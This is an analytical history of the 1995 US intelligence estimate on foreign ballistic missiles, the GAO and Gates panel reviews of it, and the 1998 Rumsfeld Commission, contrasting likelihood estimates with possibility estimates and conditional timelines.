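# The 1998 Rumsfeld Commission and Estimating Threats by What Could Happen

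## How intelligence estimates describe a missile threat

In 1996 the US Congress set up the Rumsfeld Commission, a nine-member outside panel chaired by former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, to assess the threat from foreign ballistic missiles. Its July 1998 report disagreed with the US intelligence agencies. In the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (November 1995), the agencies had concluded that no country other than the declared nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) would acquire within 15 years a ballistic missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada. The commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) concluded that hostile states could acquire the means to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, or ten in the case of Iraq.

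The two conclusions are compatible. The agencies made a likelihood estimate, a judgment of how probable an outcome is given the other side's motives and constraints. The commissioners made a possibility estimate, a judgment of what an actor could achieve if it tried, with no claim about whether it will. If North Korea and Iran both had everything they needed for a five-year programme but neither started one before 2006, the commissioners would be right about what those states could have done, and the agencies would be right that no new missile would threaten Chicago by 2010.

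### National Intelligence Estimates

The 1995 document was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the most authoritative kind of joint forecast that the US intelligence agencies produce. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), a later NIE whose main judgments the government published, opens by describing how the Council, a body of senior analysts, prepares an estimate. Policymakers, military commanders or congressional leaders usually request one, though the Council can also start one itself. A Council officer circulates terms of reference, which set the questions and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and agency representatives go through it line by line and assign a level of confidence to each key judgment. The agency heads then approve the estimate, normally several months after work begins, and it goes to the President and senior policymakers.

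Agencies that disagree with an estimate can record a dissent. The 1995 estimate had 12 dissents, according to *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. NIEs also go to the two congressional intelligence committees, although Congress has traditionally not been their main reader, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. In 2026, Banco and Landay reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that intelligence sharing with Congress and across the government had slowed and at times stopped.

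One participant in the process, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defined estimates as "considered judgments as to the likely course of events". Estimates therefore tend to focus on what is likely, though drafters can and do add less likely cases. Congress gave the Rumsfeld Commission a looser task, to assess the "nature and magnitude" of the threat, without using the word "likely".

### What a country has to build

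A ballistic missile steers only while it climbs, then falls freely along a high arc. The intelligence agencies and the Rumsfeld Commission used the same four classes of ballistic missile.

| Class | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range | under 1,000 km | China's M-11 (350 km) |
| Medium-range | 1,000 to 3,000 km | North Korea's No Dong (1,300 km) |
| Intermediate-range | 3,000 to 5,500 km | China's CSS-2 (3,100 km) |
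| Intercontinental (ICBM) | over 5,500 km | the Soviet SS-18 |

Whether a missile counts as a threat depends partly on which U.S. territory an estimate covers. Parts of Alaska lie about 5,000 km from North Korea, and Honolulu about 7,000 km, by GAO's figures. A missile from Iran would need a range of some 10,000 km to reach North America. The headline of the 1995 estimate left out Alaska and Hawaii, while the commissioners counted all 50 states, so a North Korean missile with a range of 6,000 km would count as a threat only under the commissioners' rule.

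Most of the programmes that worried Washington had grown out of the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile descended from the German V-2. The agencies thought that propulsion was what most held such countries back from an ICBM. An annex to the CIA text gives the physics. Leaving aside air friction and gravity, the speed that one stage of a missile gains is

velocity gain = specific impulse × ln (initial weight ÷ final weight)

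Specific impulse is the momentum that each kilogram of propellant delivers. The initial weight includes the propellant, and the final weight is what remains after it burns. A designer can therefore increase a missile's range by using a more energetic propellant or carrying less dead weight. Scud engines have too low a specific impulse for a long-range missile, so a country needs new engines that burn better storable liquids, or large solid-fuel motors, which can crack and fail at launch unless the maker has years of experience.

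Extra propellant brings diminishing returns, because of the logarithm in the rocket equation and because a bigger tank adds dead weight. Builders get around this with staging, in which the missile drops each spent section and lights the next. They then have to make separation and ignition work smoothly in flight.

Guidance is another obstacle, and some dissenting analysts considered it a bigger one than propulsion for a country that cannot buy guidance systems abroad. A nuclear-armed ICBM may need to land only within tens of kilometres of its target. Even so, the agencies thought developing a long-range guidance system at home might take ten years or more, and expected that a determined country could buy one within five. They saw less difficulty in the re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects the warhead from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere, because a crude, large, blunt one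 would do and information on heat shields was easy to find. The warhead is harder, since a country's first nuclear weapons tend to be heavy, and extra weight reduces the missile's range.

According to a figure that GAO took from the agencies, one country, which GAO does not name, could increase the range of its intermediate-range missile by 90 percent by cutting the payload by 70 percent. The formula above shows why range increases. An invented single-stage missile with 10 tonnes of propellant, 1 tonne of structure and a payload of 1.5 tonnes weighs 12.5 tonnes at launch and 2.5 tonnes when the propellant runs out. The ratio of these weights is 5, and its natural logarithm is 1.61. With 70 percent less payload (0.45 tonnes), the ratio is 7.9 and the logarithm is 2.07, so the missile is moving about 28 percent faster when the propellant runs out. Over short distances, range grows roughly with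 the square of speed, so this missile would fly about 65 percent farther. Over long distances, range grows even faster with speed.

A missile's range is hard to interpret without its payload. The agencies gave North Korea's Taepo Dong 2, then in development, a range of 4,000 to 6,000 km, and GAO faulted them for not stating the payload they had assumed. The commissioners wrote that lightweight versions of the same missile could fly as far as 10,000 km.

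### Capability and intent

A threat has two parts, capability (what an actor can do) and intent (what it wants to do). The 1995 estimate covered countries that had one without the other. The agencies judged that India, Israel and Japan could build ICBMs in as few as five years but were unlikely to make the investment. Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, had once spoken publicly of wanting an ICBM "to attack New York", but had no prospect of building one by 2010. The agencies forecast no ICBM from any of the four countries.

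Estimating what a country could do requires different evidence from estimating what it will do. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who long ran the CIA's estimates office, imagines an officer briefing on photographs of a new airfield. The officer first gives the runway's length as 10,000 feet, which is close to fact. The officer then calls the airfield military, which is a judgment about something already either true or false. Finally, the officer says the owners could easily lengthen the runway and possibly will. The terrain determines whether they could easily do so, but possibly nobody knows whether they will, because the owners may not have decided. Similarly, in 2007 the National Intelligence Council had high confidence that Iran had the capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually if it decided to, but did not know whether it intended to.

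In terms of probability, with 2010 as the deadline:

P(missile by 2010) = P(decision in time) × P(success by 2010, given that decision)

A likelihood estimate combines the chance that a country decides in time to build a missile with the chance that it succeeds after deciding. A possibility estimate requires only that the chance of success be comfortably above zero. For example, if the hypothetical chances are 10 percent and 60 percent, the likelihood is 6 percent. Two analysts who agreed on these numbers could still publish "unlikely by 2010" and "could do it if they tried", and readers would think they disagreed.

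The documents mixed claims about capability and intent more than their headlines suggested, and in places they conflicted, including on Iran's capability. The agencies wrote that technical and economic limits would preclude an Iranian ICBM in less than 15 years. The commissioners judged that Iran already had the technical capability and resources to demonstrate one within five years of a decision to do so. The Rumsfeld Commission also made claims about intent, for instance that North Korea and Iran each placed a high priority on threatening US territory.

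### A forecast without a start date

The commissioners' "within about five years of a decision" is a conditional timeline, a forecast that starts from an unstated date:

date of threat = date of decision + development time

The Rumsfeld Commission estimated only how long a missile would take to develop after a country decided to build one. Even a precise estimate of that time can't show when the threat will arrive unless the date of the decision is also known. For Iran, the commission wrote that the five years applied "whether that decision has already been made or is yet to be made". A decision in 1995 would mean a missile in 2000, one in 1998 would mean 2003, and one in 2010 would mean 2015. If Iran never decided to build one, there would be no date at all.

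The agencies' forecast is therefore much easier to disprove than the commission's. A new missile able to reach Chicago before the end of 2010 would have proved the agencies wrong. To prove the commissioners wrong, a critic would need to show when a state had decided to build an ICBM, and that it had then tried in earnest and taken much longer than five years. Governments do not reliably announce such decisions, and the absence of a missile in 2003 could also mean that nobody had started. The endpoint also varies. The five years end with a first test flight in one passage and with the means to strike the United States in another, and a missile that has flown once may be years from its initial operating capability, the point at which a force first has it deployed and ready for use.

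A conditional timeline can still help estimate warning time, the interval between noticing a missile programme and the missile becoming usable. If development takes five years and the programme stays hidden for the first three, the warning time is two years, whatever the date of the decision. The commissioners stressed this point, writing that the United States might not be aware of the decision for "several of those years".

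It is easy to omit the condition that the five years run from a decision. The Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment* says that a Third World country could develop and deploy a missile threat "in as little as five years". Without any mention of a decision, a reader in 1998 would naturally count from 1998.

### The word "could"

Kent pointed out in a footnote that intelligence writers used "could" both as a synonym for "possible" and as shorthand for having a capability, as in "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar. The second use describes what the actor has the means to do. Strictly speaking, neither use indicates how likely the event is. Kent wanted writers to reserve "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and to which analysts could assign no odds, so that readers would see the need for contingency planning. The National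 Intelligence Council later adopted much the same rule for "might" and "may".

Readers assign odds to "could" even when an estimate gives none. Cirincione (2000), in *Assessing the Assessment*, complained that the word means "remotely possible" to some people and "will" to others. Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova, in *Verbal Probabilities*, told participants that a batch of laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours and asked which duration was "possible". Participants tended to choose high or maximal values, which are unlikely. Teigen and Filkukova (2013), in *Can > Will*, reported that people nonetheless think such extreme "can" predictions are probable. If these findings carry over to missile forecasts, a statement of what Iran could do will describe something near the limit of its abilities, and many readers will expect it to happen.

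Even professional estimators can mean different odds by the same phrase. In 1951 Kent's office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

### What depended on the wording

The agencies wrote the 1995 estimate to support decisions on missile defence for North America. At the time, Congress and the Clinton administration were arguing over a multibillion-dollar system to protect the whole country from a small attack. The administration's plan, known as "3+3", was to develop the technology until 2000 and then decide whether to deploy it by 2003. If the decision was not to deploy, work would continue and the United States would remain three years from a working defence.

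Such a plan is sensible if warning time is longer than three years. The agencies expected to detect an ICBM programme many years before deployment, which left plenty of time to build a defence. By the commissioners' figures, a programme could take five years and might go unnoticed for several of them, so a government that waited for evidence before it began to build could be too late. That conclusion does not depend on how likely an attack is, and it supports shortening the building time or improving surveillance. Deciding whether to deploy a defence immediately, at great expense, is harder without some estimate of that likelihood.

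The commissioners took no position on how to respond, since Congress had not asked for one. Cerniello's *Rumsfeld Panel Releases Report on Missile Threat to U.S.* reported that congressional Republicans took the commission's report as grounds for immediate deployment, while the administration stood by the agencies' view that such a threat was unlikely before 2010.

Deployment would also have conflicted with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Both feared that a missile defence on one side would lead the other to build more missiles, and both promised not to deploy a defence of their national territory. The treaty allowed each side two local sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. A defence of all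 50 states would have exceeded those limits, so Washington would have had to persuade Moscow to amend the treaty or give six months' notice and leave it.

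## 1995 to 1996: The estimate and its two reviews

The 1995 estimate, NIE 95-19, was secret, so most people who argued about it in 1996 worked from testimony, letters and a summary that the *Washington Times* printed that May. The CIA released the text, with deletions, in May 2024. The estimate states its main judgment without qualification, but its reasoning includes a good deal about what countries could do as well as what they probably would do.

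### What the agencies assessed

The analysts considered 18 countries that either had a ballistic or cruise missile programme or had the technology to start one. They looked at each country's political motivation, technical capability and economic strength. They excluded the declared nuclear powers, except to consider the chance of an unauthorised launch from Russia or China, which they called remote. They also "did not attempt to account for alternative economic and political futures", so the forecast did not cover, for instance, a reunified Korea.

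The main judgment was that no new country "will" acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states by 2010. Further on, the agencies used softer words, calling North Korea "unlikely" to obtain the technology for a longer-range ICBM and the likelihood of any Third World country developing an ICBM by 2010 "low". Someone who read only the main judgment would think the chance was zero.

These are all likelihood estimates, but the agencies made possibility estimates too. They wrote that they sometimes gave two forecasts, one for the most likely pace of development and one for "the most aggressive, but reasonable pace". Their estimate that India, Israel and Japan could build an ICBM in five years if motivated was a conditional timeline, much like those the Rumsfeld Commission later gave for North Korea and Iran.

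An annex on countries with "capabilities but no motivation" explained why the agencies expected none of the three to try. India worried most about China and Pakistan, and a much shorter-range missile could reach both. Japan would build such weapons only if the balance of power in the Pacific shifted, its alliance with the United States collapsed and it felt far more threatened. For hostile countries, the agencies relied on capability instead. They judged that these countries lacked the means to build an ICBM that could reach the 48 states, so whether they wanted one mattered much less.

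### North Korea and the 2010 deadline

North Korea came closest to being able to hit the United States. Its Taepo Dong 2 apparently consisted of a No Dong missile on top of a much larger first stage. At the upper end of its estimated range, it might reach parts of Alaska and the far western end of the Hawaiian chain, though nowhere within 1,000 km of Honolulu. The agencies disagreed about when it would be ready. In one view, a flight test could come as early as 1996 and the missile could be operational by 2000. In another, tests were unlikely before 2000 and the missile would be operational no earlier than 2005. On either view, North Korea might be able to hit part of the United States well before 2010. This was consistent with the main judgment only because that judgment left out Alaska and Hawaii.

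North Korea would need new engines and better guidance to reach the other 48 states. The analysts doubted that any hostile country could develop large enough solid-fuel motors on its own before 2010. North Korea's economy was weak, and it could not test a long-range missile without flying it over Russia, China, Japan or South Korea. The agencies thought North Korea could have a longer-range ICBM in service sometime after 2010 if its funding lasted.

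The agencies also described a faster case, in which North Korea had a more aggressive programme than they thought likely and progressed "faster than we think is possible". It might then have an operational missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km as early as 2010. Substantial foreign help would make this pace more likely. A range of 10,000 km is enough to reach Los Angeles, so this case was an exception to the agencies' main judgment. The exception is hard to interpret, because progress faster than is possible should have no chance of happening, with or without foreign help. Presumably the agencies meant that such progress was very improbable, in which case their main judgment should have included the words "very probably".

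### Foreign help and warning

The agencies called foreign assistance "a wild card" because it sometimes let a country solve difficult problems quickly, which made timelines hard to predict. (The Rumsfeld Commission objected to the phrase in 1998, arguing that such help was already routine.) The agencies expected export controls to keep the help limited. Twenty-eight governments had agreed under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), begun in 1987, to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kg for 300 km, along with the parts and technology to make them. The agencies credited the regime with helping to end missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. They conceded that it could not stop engineers from passing on what they knew, or block most technology with civilian uses. China had promised to follow the rules but was still transferring relevant technology.

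The estimate also expected that no country with ICBMs would sell one, because a sale would openly violate the Missile Technology Control Regime and the buyer might later turn the missile on the seller. It judged that converting a purchased space launcher would save little time, since fitting new guidance and a re-entry vehicle to an unfamiliar rocket would be about as hard as building an ICBM.

The agencies thought they were likely to detect any home-grown long-range missile programme "many years before deployment". At a Senate hearing on 4 December 1996, John McLaughlin, vice chairman for estimates at the National Intelligence Council, said he was confident that they would detect a flight test at least five years before deployment (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Intelligence Analysis of the Long Range Missile Threat to the United States*, 1997). That was longer than the three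 years the Clinton administration allowed for building a missile defence. But the forecast applied to programmes that a country carried out by itself. A country that obtained an engine or guidance system from abroad could skip some of the work that analysts would be watching for.

### The veto and the charge of politicisation

The estimate soon became part of a fight over the defence budget. On 28 December 1995 President Clinton vetoed a defence bill that would have required a national missile defence by 2003. His veto message described the long-range missile threat as one "that our Intelligence Community does not foresee in the coming decade". Earlier that month the CIA had told two Democratic senators in writing that the bill overstated the future threat.

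Some Republicans suspected that the analysts had written what the White House wanted. One member of the Senate intelligence committee said on the Senate floor that the estimate was "dramatically influenced by the White House". In *Potential Threat of Nuclear Missiles* (Kyl 1996), Jon Kyl, a Republican on the same committee, remarked on the "apparent modification" of the agencies' view. He later explained that he had asked whether politics might be the reason because the facts did not seem to have changed since 1993. In *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* (Spring 1996), Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, told Congress that the estimate was fatally flawed and that it was enough to know it might have been "cooked". Spring was judging the analysts by what they might have done, and he offered little evidence beyond the administration's motive.

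The critics also had substantive arguments. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, argued in *Memorandum on the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1996) that the agencies had relied on benign assumptions. He pointed out that the MTCR was voluntary and had no means of enforcement. Missile guidance parts on their way from Russia to Iraq had recently been intercepted in Jordan, and Russia was marketing versions of two of its ICBMs as space launchers. Spence also doubted that friendly countries would stay uninterested in ICBMs. India might want them to keep the United States out of a war with Pakistan, and Japan might lose faith in American protection. Spring added that American intelligence had been late to foresee the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991.

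The evidence about exports was stronger than the scenarios for India and Japan. Guidance parts had left Russia, so leaks did happen, though this does not show how much sooner Iraq could have built an ICBM. The scenarios show only that the forecast could fail. Spence called the Indian scenario "conceivable" but did not say how likely it was.

### GAO's five standards

Spence asked GAO to examine the estimate. The CIA, the State Department and the Defense Department refused to cooperate, and the CIA argued that oversight of intelligence belonged to other bodies in Congress. GAO's staff therefore judged the document as written and did not assess the missile threat. They took five standards from the published views of senior intelligence officials, from three commissions and from a CIA guide for analysts. GAO reported in August 1996 that the estimate met two of the five.

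| Standard | GAO's finding |
|---|---|
| Give odds for key judgments where feasible, and do not overstate certainty | Not met |
| Identify assumptions explicitly | Not met |
| Explore less likely futures that would change the estimate | Not met |
| Allow dissenting views | Met |
| State what the agencies do not know | Met |

GAO objected that the main judgment implied a 100 percent chance of being right, even though the agencies wrote of "substantial uncertainties" and listed gaps in their information. GAO quoted a 1992 remark by Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, against exaggerating certainty to look decisive: "We are analysts, not umpires". The agencies attached almost no numbers to their other judgments, but one of two related estimates from 1993 had explained that a "small but significant chance" meant 10 to 30 percent.

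GAO also listed assumptions that the agencies had presented as judgments:

- The MTCR would continue to limit transfers significantly.
- No country with ICBMs would sell them.
- Three countries with the skill and money to build an ICBM would not want one that could reach the United States.
- A country could not develop an ICBM without about five years of flight tests.
- An attack with cruise missiles from ships offshore was feasible but unlikely.

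Three more were classified. GAO objected that readers could not tell how well the evidence supported these claims, but it did not show that any of them was false. For the claim that nobody would sell an ICBM, it found only one paragraph of support, with no evidence on whether members of the MTCR had sold missiles or missile technology before.

The lack of alternative futures follows from the same problem. An analyst constructs an alternative future by changing an assumption, for example by supposing that countries stop honouring the MTCR. The agencies had explored some unlikely technical options in 1995 but no political or economic ones. Both 1993 estimates had included alternative futures, and each was more than three times as long as the 1995 estimate.

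GAO's comparison with 1993 also bears on the charge of politicisation. GAO found that the judgments in the three estimates were worded very differently but did not contradict one another. The 1993 drafters had mentioned unlikely, unfavourable outcomes more often, so the threat may have looked lower to critics partly because passages about what could go wrong had disappeared. There was also some new information. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Panel endorses US National Intelligence Council assessment of missile threat* (1996) quotes Gates saying that North Korea's programme was "going more slowly than was anticipated in 1993".

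### The Gates panel

By then Gates had led a review of his own. Congress had ordered the director of central intelligence, John Deutch, to have outsiders examine the estimate, and Deutch chose Gates to chair a panel of seven that also included the physicist Sidney Drell and Henry Rowen, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council. The panel had access to the analysts and to the supporting material that GAO had never seen. Its unclassified report, the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), was unanimous.

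The panel found no evidence of politicisation, and called it "irresponsible" to challenge the analysts' integrity merely because one disagreed with them. It blamed senior managers for being too hands-off. They had not warned the analysts how sensitive the subject was, and had allowed a rushed final draft after months of delay. The panel called the result "politically naive".

The Pentagon's Ballistic Missile Defense Organization had asked the intelligence agencies about threats to the United States, and Space Command had asked about threats to North America and to American forces and allies overseas. The agencies narrowed these requests to North America and then focused their main judgment on the 48 contiguous states. The panel called the failure to consider Alaska and Hawaii more fully "foolish from every possible perspective" and recalled that an attack on Hawaii had brought the United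 States into the Second World War.

On the main question, the panel thought the agencies had a stronger case than their estimate presented. China had taken more than 20 years to develop its CSS-3 missile, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher, both with far greater resources than North Korea had. A country that secretly bought every part it needed would still take a long time to make the parts work together, even with foreign engineers. It would also have to test the missile in flight. No country had ever developed a multistage long-range missile without doing so, and the panel could not imagine one putting a nuclear warhead, perhaps made from most of its fissile material, on an untested rocket. The panel concluded that the United States was unlikely to face a Third World ICBM before 2010, even allowing for foreign help. No hostile state had a missile able to reach the 48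 contiguous states by then.

This is better evidence than the agencies' bare assertion, because it draws on what other countries' programmes had required. But those programmes were few, and their builders had their own reasons for going fast or slowly. The panel mainly criticised the agencies for neglecting governments' motives for building missiles, which it thought affect what a country has to build. A missile meant to terrorise a city needs much less accuracy than one meant to destroy an air base. A government might even assemble something that looked like an ICBM and never test it, simply to intimidate the United States. The agencies had listed some possible shortcuts, including basic guidance and limited testing, but they discussed motive mainly as deterrence and prestige.

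### Why the agencies dismissed two kinds of missile

The panel also found that the agencies had treated ballistic and cruise missiles inconsistently. A cruise missile flies through the atmosphere like a small aircraft, and a country without an ICBM might launch one from a ship off the American coast. The agencies dismissed the ballistic threat because hostile countries lacked the technology, largely regardless of motive. They agreed that a cruise missile attack was technically feasible, but dismissed it because they saw no good reason for anyone to choose it.

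Each argument is valid by itself, since a threat is improbable if a country is unlikely to try or unlikely to succeed. But the technical argument had much stronger evidence, from decades of experience with rockets. The argument about motive relied on the analysts' view that there were better ways to deliver such a weapon, and the panel had discussed several reasons an adversary might disagree.

The panel had the same concern about short-range ballistic missiles launched from ships. The agencies had treated range as one of the hardest technical obstacles for a new missile power, but a country could get around it by driving a Scud launcher onto a transport ship and sailing closer. The agencies had said little about this option beyond calling it possible but difficult. The panel wanted them to give it more attention, although Gates told the Senate that most members thought a cruise missile would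 be more attractive.

### The agencies' reply

McLaughlin defended the estimate at the December hearing as sound. He denied that any administration official had tried to shape it, and attributed the changes since 1993 to new information. He also pointed out that the second key judgment had described the threat to Alaska and Hawaii. He conceded that the reaction to the main judgment might have been different if the drafters had written that they "judge" no country will build such a missile. But he did not want to weaken the judgment itself, because the analysts were as sure as the wording implied.

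David Osias, who had overseen the drafting, explained how confident the analysts were. The head of the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization had asked for the "earliest dates for deployment that could reasonably be expected", so the analysts looked for the date before which a country had only a 5 percent chance of deploying an ICBM. Considering only technology and foreign help, they found that this date fell after 2010 for every country, which meant that each had less than a 5 percent chance of deploying one by 2010. The chance fell further when they also considered motives and money. Osias conceded that these figures were somewhat subjective and that the estimate did not include them.

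By Osias's account, the estimate mostly gave the earliest reasonable dates for ICBMs, though critics read it as a forecast of the most likely outcome. The agencies' best guess was that the missiles would come much later, and that some countries would never try to build them. Osias argued that the estimate needed no separate alternative futures, since nearly everything in it was already unlikely. That does not really answer GAO, which wanted to see what would happen if an assumption failed. The analysts had allowed for some foreign help, but not for a revolution or the collapse of export controls.

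Printing the odds would also have helped readers see that "no country" still left some chance that at least one would succeed. The agencies considered North Korea, Iran and Iraq the hostile states most capable of building an ICBM. If each had a 5 percent chance by 2010, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 14 percent. On Osias's reasoning the true figure was lower, and probably much lower, because 5 percent was a ceiling for each country before taking its motives into account.

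James Woolsey, Gates's successor as director of central intelligence, thought the agencies might well have given a plausible answer to a narrow question. They had asked when currently hostile countries could build, mostly by themselves, standard-design ICBMs that could reach the lower 48 states. Woolsey thought each qualification limited what a president could conclude from the answer. A country might strap several small boosters together, or use a biological warhead, which is easier to make than a nuclear one. Woolsey said that if Clinton had relied on this estimate when he vetoed the defence bill, it was "a serious error".

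McLaughlin replied that nothing in the estimate said the United States should not have a missile defence. Gates accepted that a Third World ICBM was unlikely before 2010, but he still thought it "absurd" that the country could not stop even one stray missile, and he favoured a basic defence. He was speaking for himself, as his panel had never discussed the matter.

### A standing red team

Although the Gates panel endorsed the agencies' main conclusion, it thought they had failed to ask what would happen if an adversary did something they did not expect. It recommended a red team, a group of technically inventive people who would look for ways a missile threat could arise before 2010. The team would keep working after the estimate was finished, so the United States would have time to respond to anything new. In one example Gates gave the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, analysts had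 underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme partly because they did not expect Saddam Hussein to enrich uranium with calutrons, a method Americans considered obsolete.

Woolsey wanted a more practical exercise, in which young engineers would see what they could assemble from parts on the international market. Either team would produce possibility estimates. It could find a route the analysts had overlooked, but its success would not show that North Korea was likely to do the same.

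Gates wanted the agencies to commission the red team themselves. In 1976 a presidential advisory board had imposed a red team, known as Team B, on them to reassess Soviet strategic forces. Like the later Rumsfeld Commission, Team B originated outside the agencies. Many in the agencies believed its sponsors had picked members who would reach the conclusions the sponsors wanted, and Gates thought the resentment had set back the use of outside critics by a decade.

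## 1998: The Rumsfeld Commission's method and findings

The Rumsfeld Commission did much of what the Gates panel had wanted a red team to do, but it reported to Congress rather than to the intelligence agencies. Its members looked for the quickest ways a hostile state could get a missile able to reach the United States, without estimating how likely any state was to try.

### Nine members and six months

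Congress ordered the study in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1997. Party leaders in the House and Senate nominated the members, and George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, appointed them. The physicist Richard Garwin, one of the Democrats' nominees, wrote in *What we did* (1998) that Republicans nominated six members and Democrats three.

| Member | Background | Nominated by |
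|---|---|---|
| Donald Rumsfeld (chairman) | Defence secretary under Ford | Republicans |
| Barry Blechman | Arms control official under Carter | Democrats |
| Lee Butler | Former head of Strategic Air Command | Democrats |
| Richard Garwin | Physicist who helped build the hydrogen bomb | Democrats |
| William Graham | Science adviser to Reagan | Republicans |
| William Schneider | State Department official under Reagan | Republicans |
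| Larry Welch | Former Air Force chief of staff | Republicans |
| Paul Wolfowitz | Dean of a school of international affairs | Republicans |
| James Woolsey | Director of central intelligence under Clinton | Republicans |

At least one of them had already taken a side, since Woolsey had criticised the 1995 estimate for answering too narrow a question.

The panel first met on 14 January 1998 and had six months to report. It held more than 30 full days of meetings, according to Garwin's *Count on Rumsfeld, Not the Missile Shield* (2000). It received about 200 briefings from more than 300 people, according to Rumsfeld's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat* (1999).

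The agencies gave the commissioners all their intelligence on the subject, whatever its classification. Graham told the Senate Armed Services Committee in September 1998 that perhaps only the director of central intelligence and one or two very senior officials had such wide access. Analysts normally see the most secret material only when it bears on their own subject, so a specialist on Iran might miss a report about North Korea that was also relevant to Iran. The commissioners also had three more years of evidence than the drafters of the 1995 estimate, so some of their disagreement with the agencies may have come from the evidence they saw rather than their method.

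The Rumsfeld Commission, whose full name was the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, described its scope in its *Charter and Organization*. It considered missiles that a hostile state might launch from its own territory, from another country, or from ships and aircraft. It left out cruise missiles and did not study how the United States should respond. The full 307-page report was secret. The public got a 27-page summary with some attachments, so outsiders could not check most of the evidence.

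### Agreement among people who disagreed

The 1995 estimate had 12 dissents. The commission's members could also add dissenting footnotes, preferably backed by at least two members, but none did. Garwin credited this to Rumsfeld, who insisted that every member review and agree to every word. Whenever their views seemed to be diverging, the members asked for more briefings, and they were briefed on some subjects three times.

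Rumsfeld thought unanimity mattered more because the report was secret. When experts disagree in a public report, readers can study the arguments and decide for themselves, but when the report is secret, anyone who dislikes the findings can dismiss them by pointing to the disagreement.

The agreement also carried weight because the members wanted different policies, so critics could hardly say that all nine had exaggerated the threat to sell a missile defence. Blechman told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in October 1998 that he favoured a limited missile defence once the technology was ready, with treaty changes negotiated with Russia. Graham told the same hearing that the country would never have an effective defence while its policy rested on the ABM Treaty. Garwin thought the system then in development would not work against the threats the commission described.

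All nine members signed the report, but it is easier to agree on what is possible than on what is likely. A member who expected North Korea to build an ICBM and one who thought it never would could both agree that it was able to. The signatures are good evidence that informed people of different politics found the technical case plausible, but not that they agreed on the odds, which the commission never gave.

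### Measuring what was left to do

The agencies usually started from what they knew a country had done. They added up its tests, factories and deployed missiles and judged from these how far it had got. The commissioners called their own approach a complement to this one, and they began with three questions:

1. What is known about a country's missile industry, its efforts to get foreign help, and the scale and pace of its programme?
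2. What is not known about each of these?
3. Could a country intent on threatening the United States buy or steal what it needed, and then run its programme so as to leave as little time as possible between discovery and deployment?

Because the third question assumes the country's intent, a "yes" shows that a determined government has a way to do it, but not that any government is that determined.

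The commissioners then looked at each programme in three ways. First, they examined what the country already had, including its deployed missiles, military doctrine, warheads, factories and the foreign help it had received. Second, they compared North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan to see how these countries had helped one another overcome technical obstacles and how fast a determined country could move. Third, they examined the resources going into each programme.

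The commissioners called these resources inputs. Inputs included the money a poor country diverted from other uses, the technology and expertise it sought abroad, the urgency with which it built facilities above and below ground, and the extra cost and delay it would accept to keep its work hidden. An analyst who waits for outputs, such as flight tests and production rates, may learn of a programme only when it is nearly finished. Inputs give earlier notice but are harder to interpret, since a government might build the same tunnel for a medium-range missile or an ICBM.

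Welch, the former Air Force chief of staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the difference came down to asking "What's left?" He said counting past achievements had worked for assessing the Soviet Union because it developed its own weapons, but worked less well for a country that could import the next step. The commissioners therefore asked what a country still had to do before the first flight of a long-range missile, and which of those things it could not get from someone else.

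The Rumsfeld Commission's best example was Pakistan, which in April 1998 tested the Ghauri, its version of North Korea's No Dong missile, with a range of 1,300 km. The Commission wrote that no known pattern of technical development, in Pakistan or elsewhere, would have predicted the test. Pakistan's dealings with North Korea were a better guide than its own record.

Graham gave the senators another example. The commissioners had learned that Iran had received technology for the RD-214, a Soviet rocket engine used in a medium-range missile and a space launcher. They asked the agencies how far an Iranian missile with that engine could fly. As Graham understood the answer, the agencies did not know, because they had not seen Iran build one. The commissioners thought the engine's known performance was enough to calculate the range, so they paid outside engineers to do it. Such a calculation is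 useful even if Iran never builds the missile, as long as nobody takes it as evidence that Iran is building one.

The comparison of the four countries was less secure, because its results depended on which programmes the commissioners chose. The Gates panel had pointed to the long development times of Chinese and Indian rockets. The commissioners called the American and Soviet experience "irrelevant" and looked at countries that had recently acquired missiles with foreign help. These countries' access to technology was closer to Iran's, but the missiles they had acquired so quickly were shorter-range. None of the four had yet flown an ICBM.

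### Going beyond the hard evidence

The commissioners assumed that a country determined to build a long-range missile would know how the United States was watching and would do its best to hide and mislead. Analysts would therefore have to extrapolate beyond what the hard evidence "unequivocally supports". The commissioners accepted this because they thought it was worse to consider only what was known. Assessments made that way, the Rumsfeld Commission wrote, lagged the real programmes by two to eight years and missed some completely.

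That record is a serious argument against waiting for certainty, but it includes only cases in which analysts underestimated a programme, and the public summary has no count of overestimates. In the 2002 Frontline interview *Richard Garwin*, Garwin described an overestimate from the 1960s, when Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, justified a missile defence by saying that China had an ICBM on the test pad and might launch it within six weeks. China took another 11 years. Without counts of both kinds of error, a reader cannot tell whether extrapolation would have made the estimates more accurate or only more alarming.

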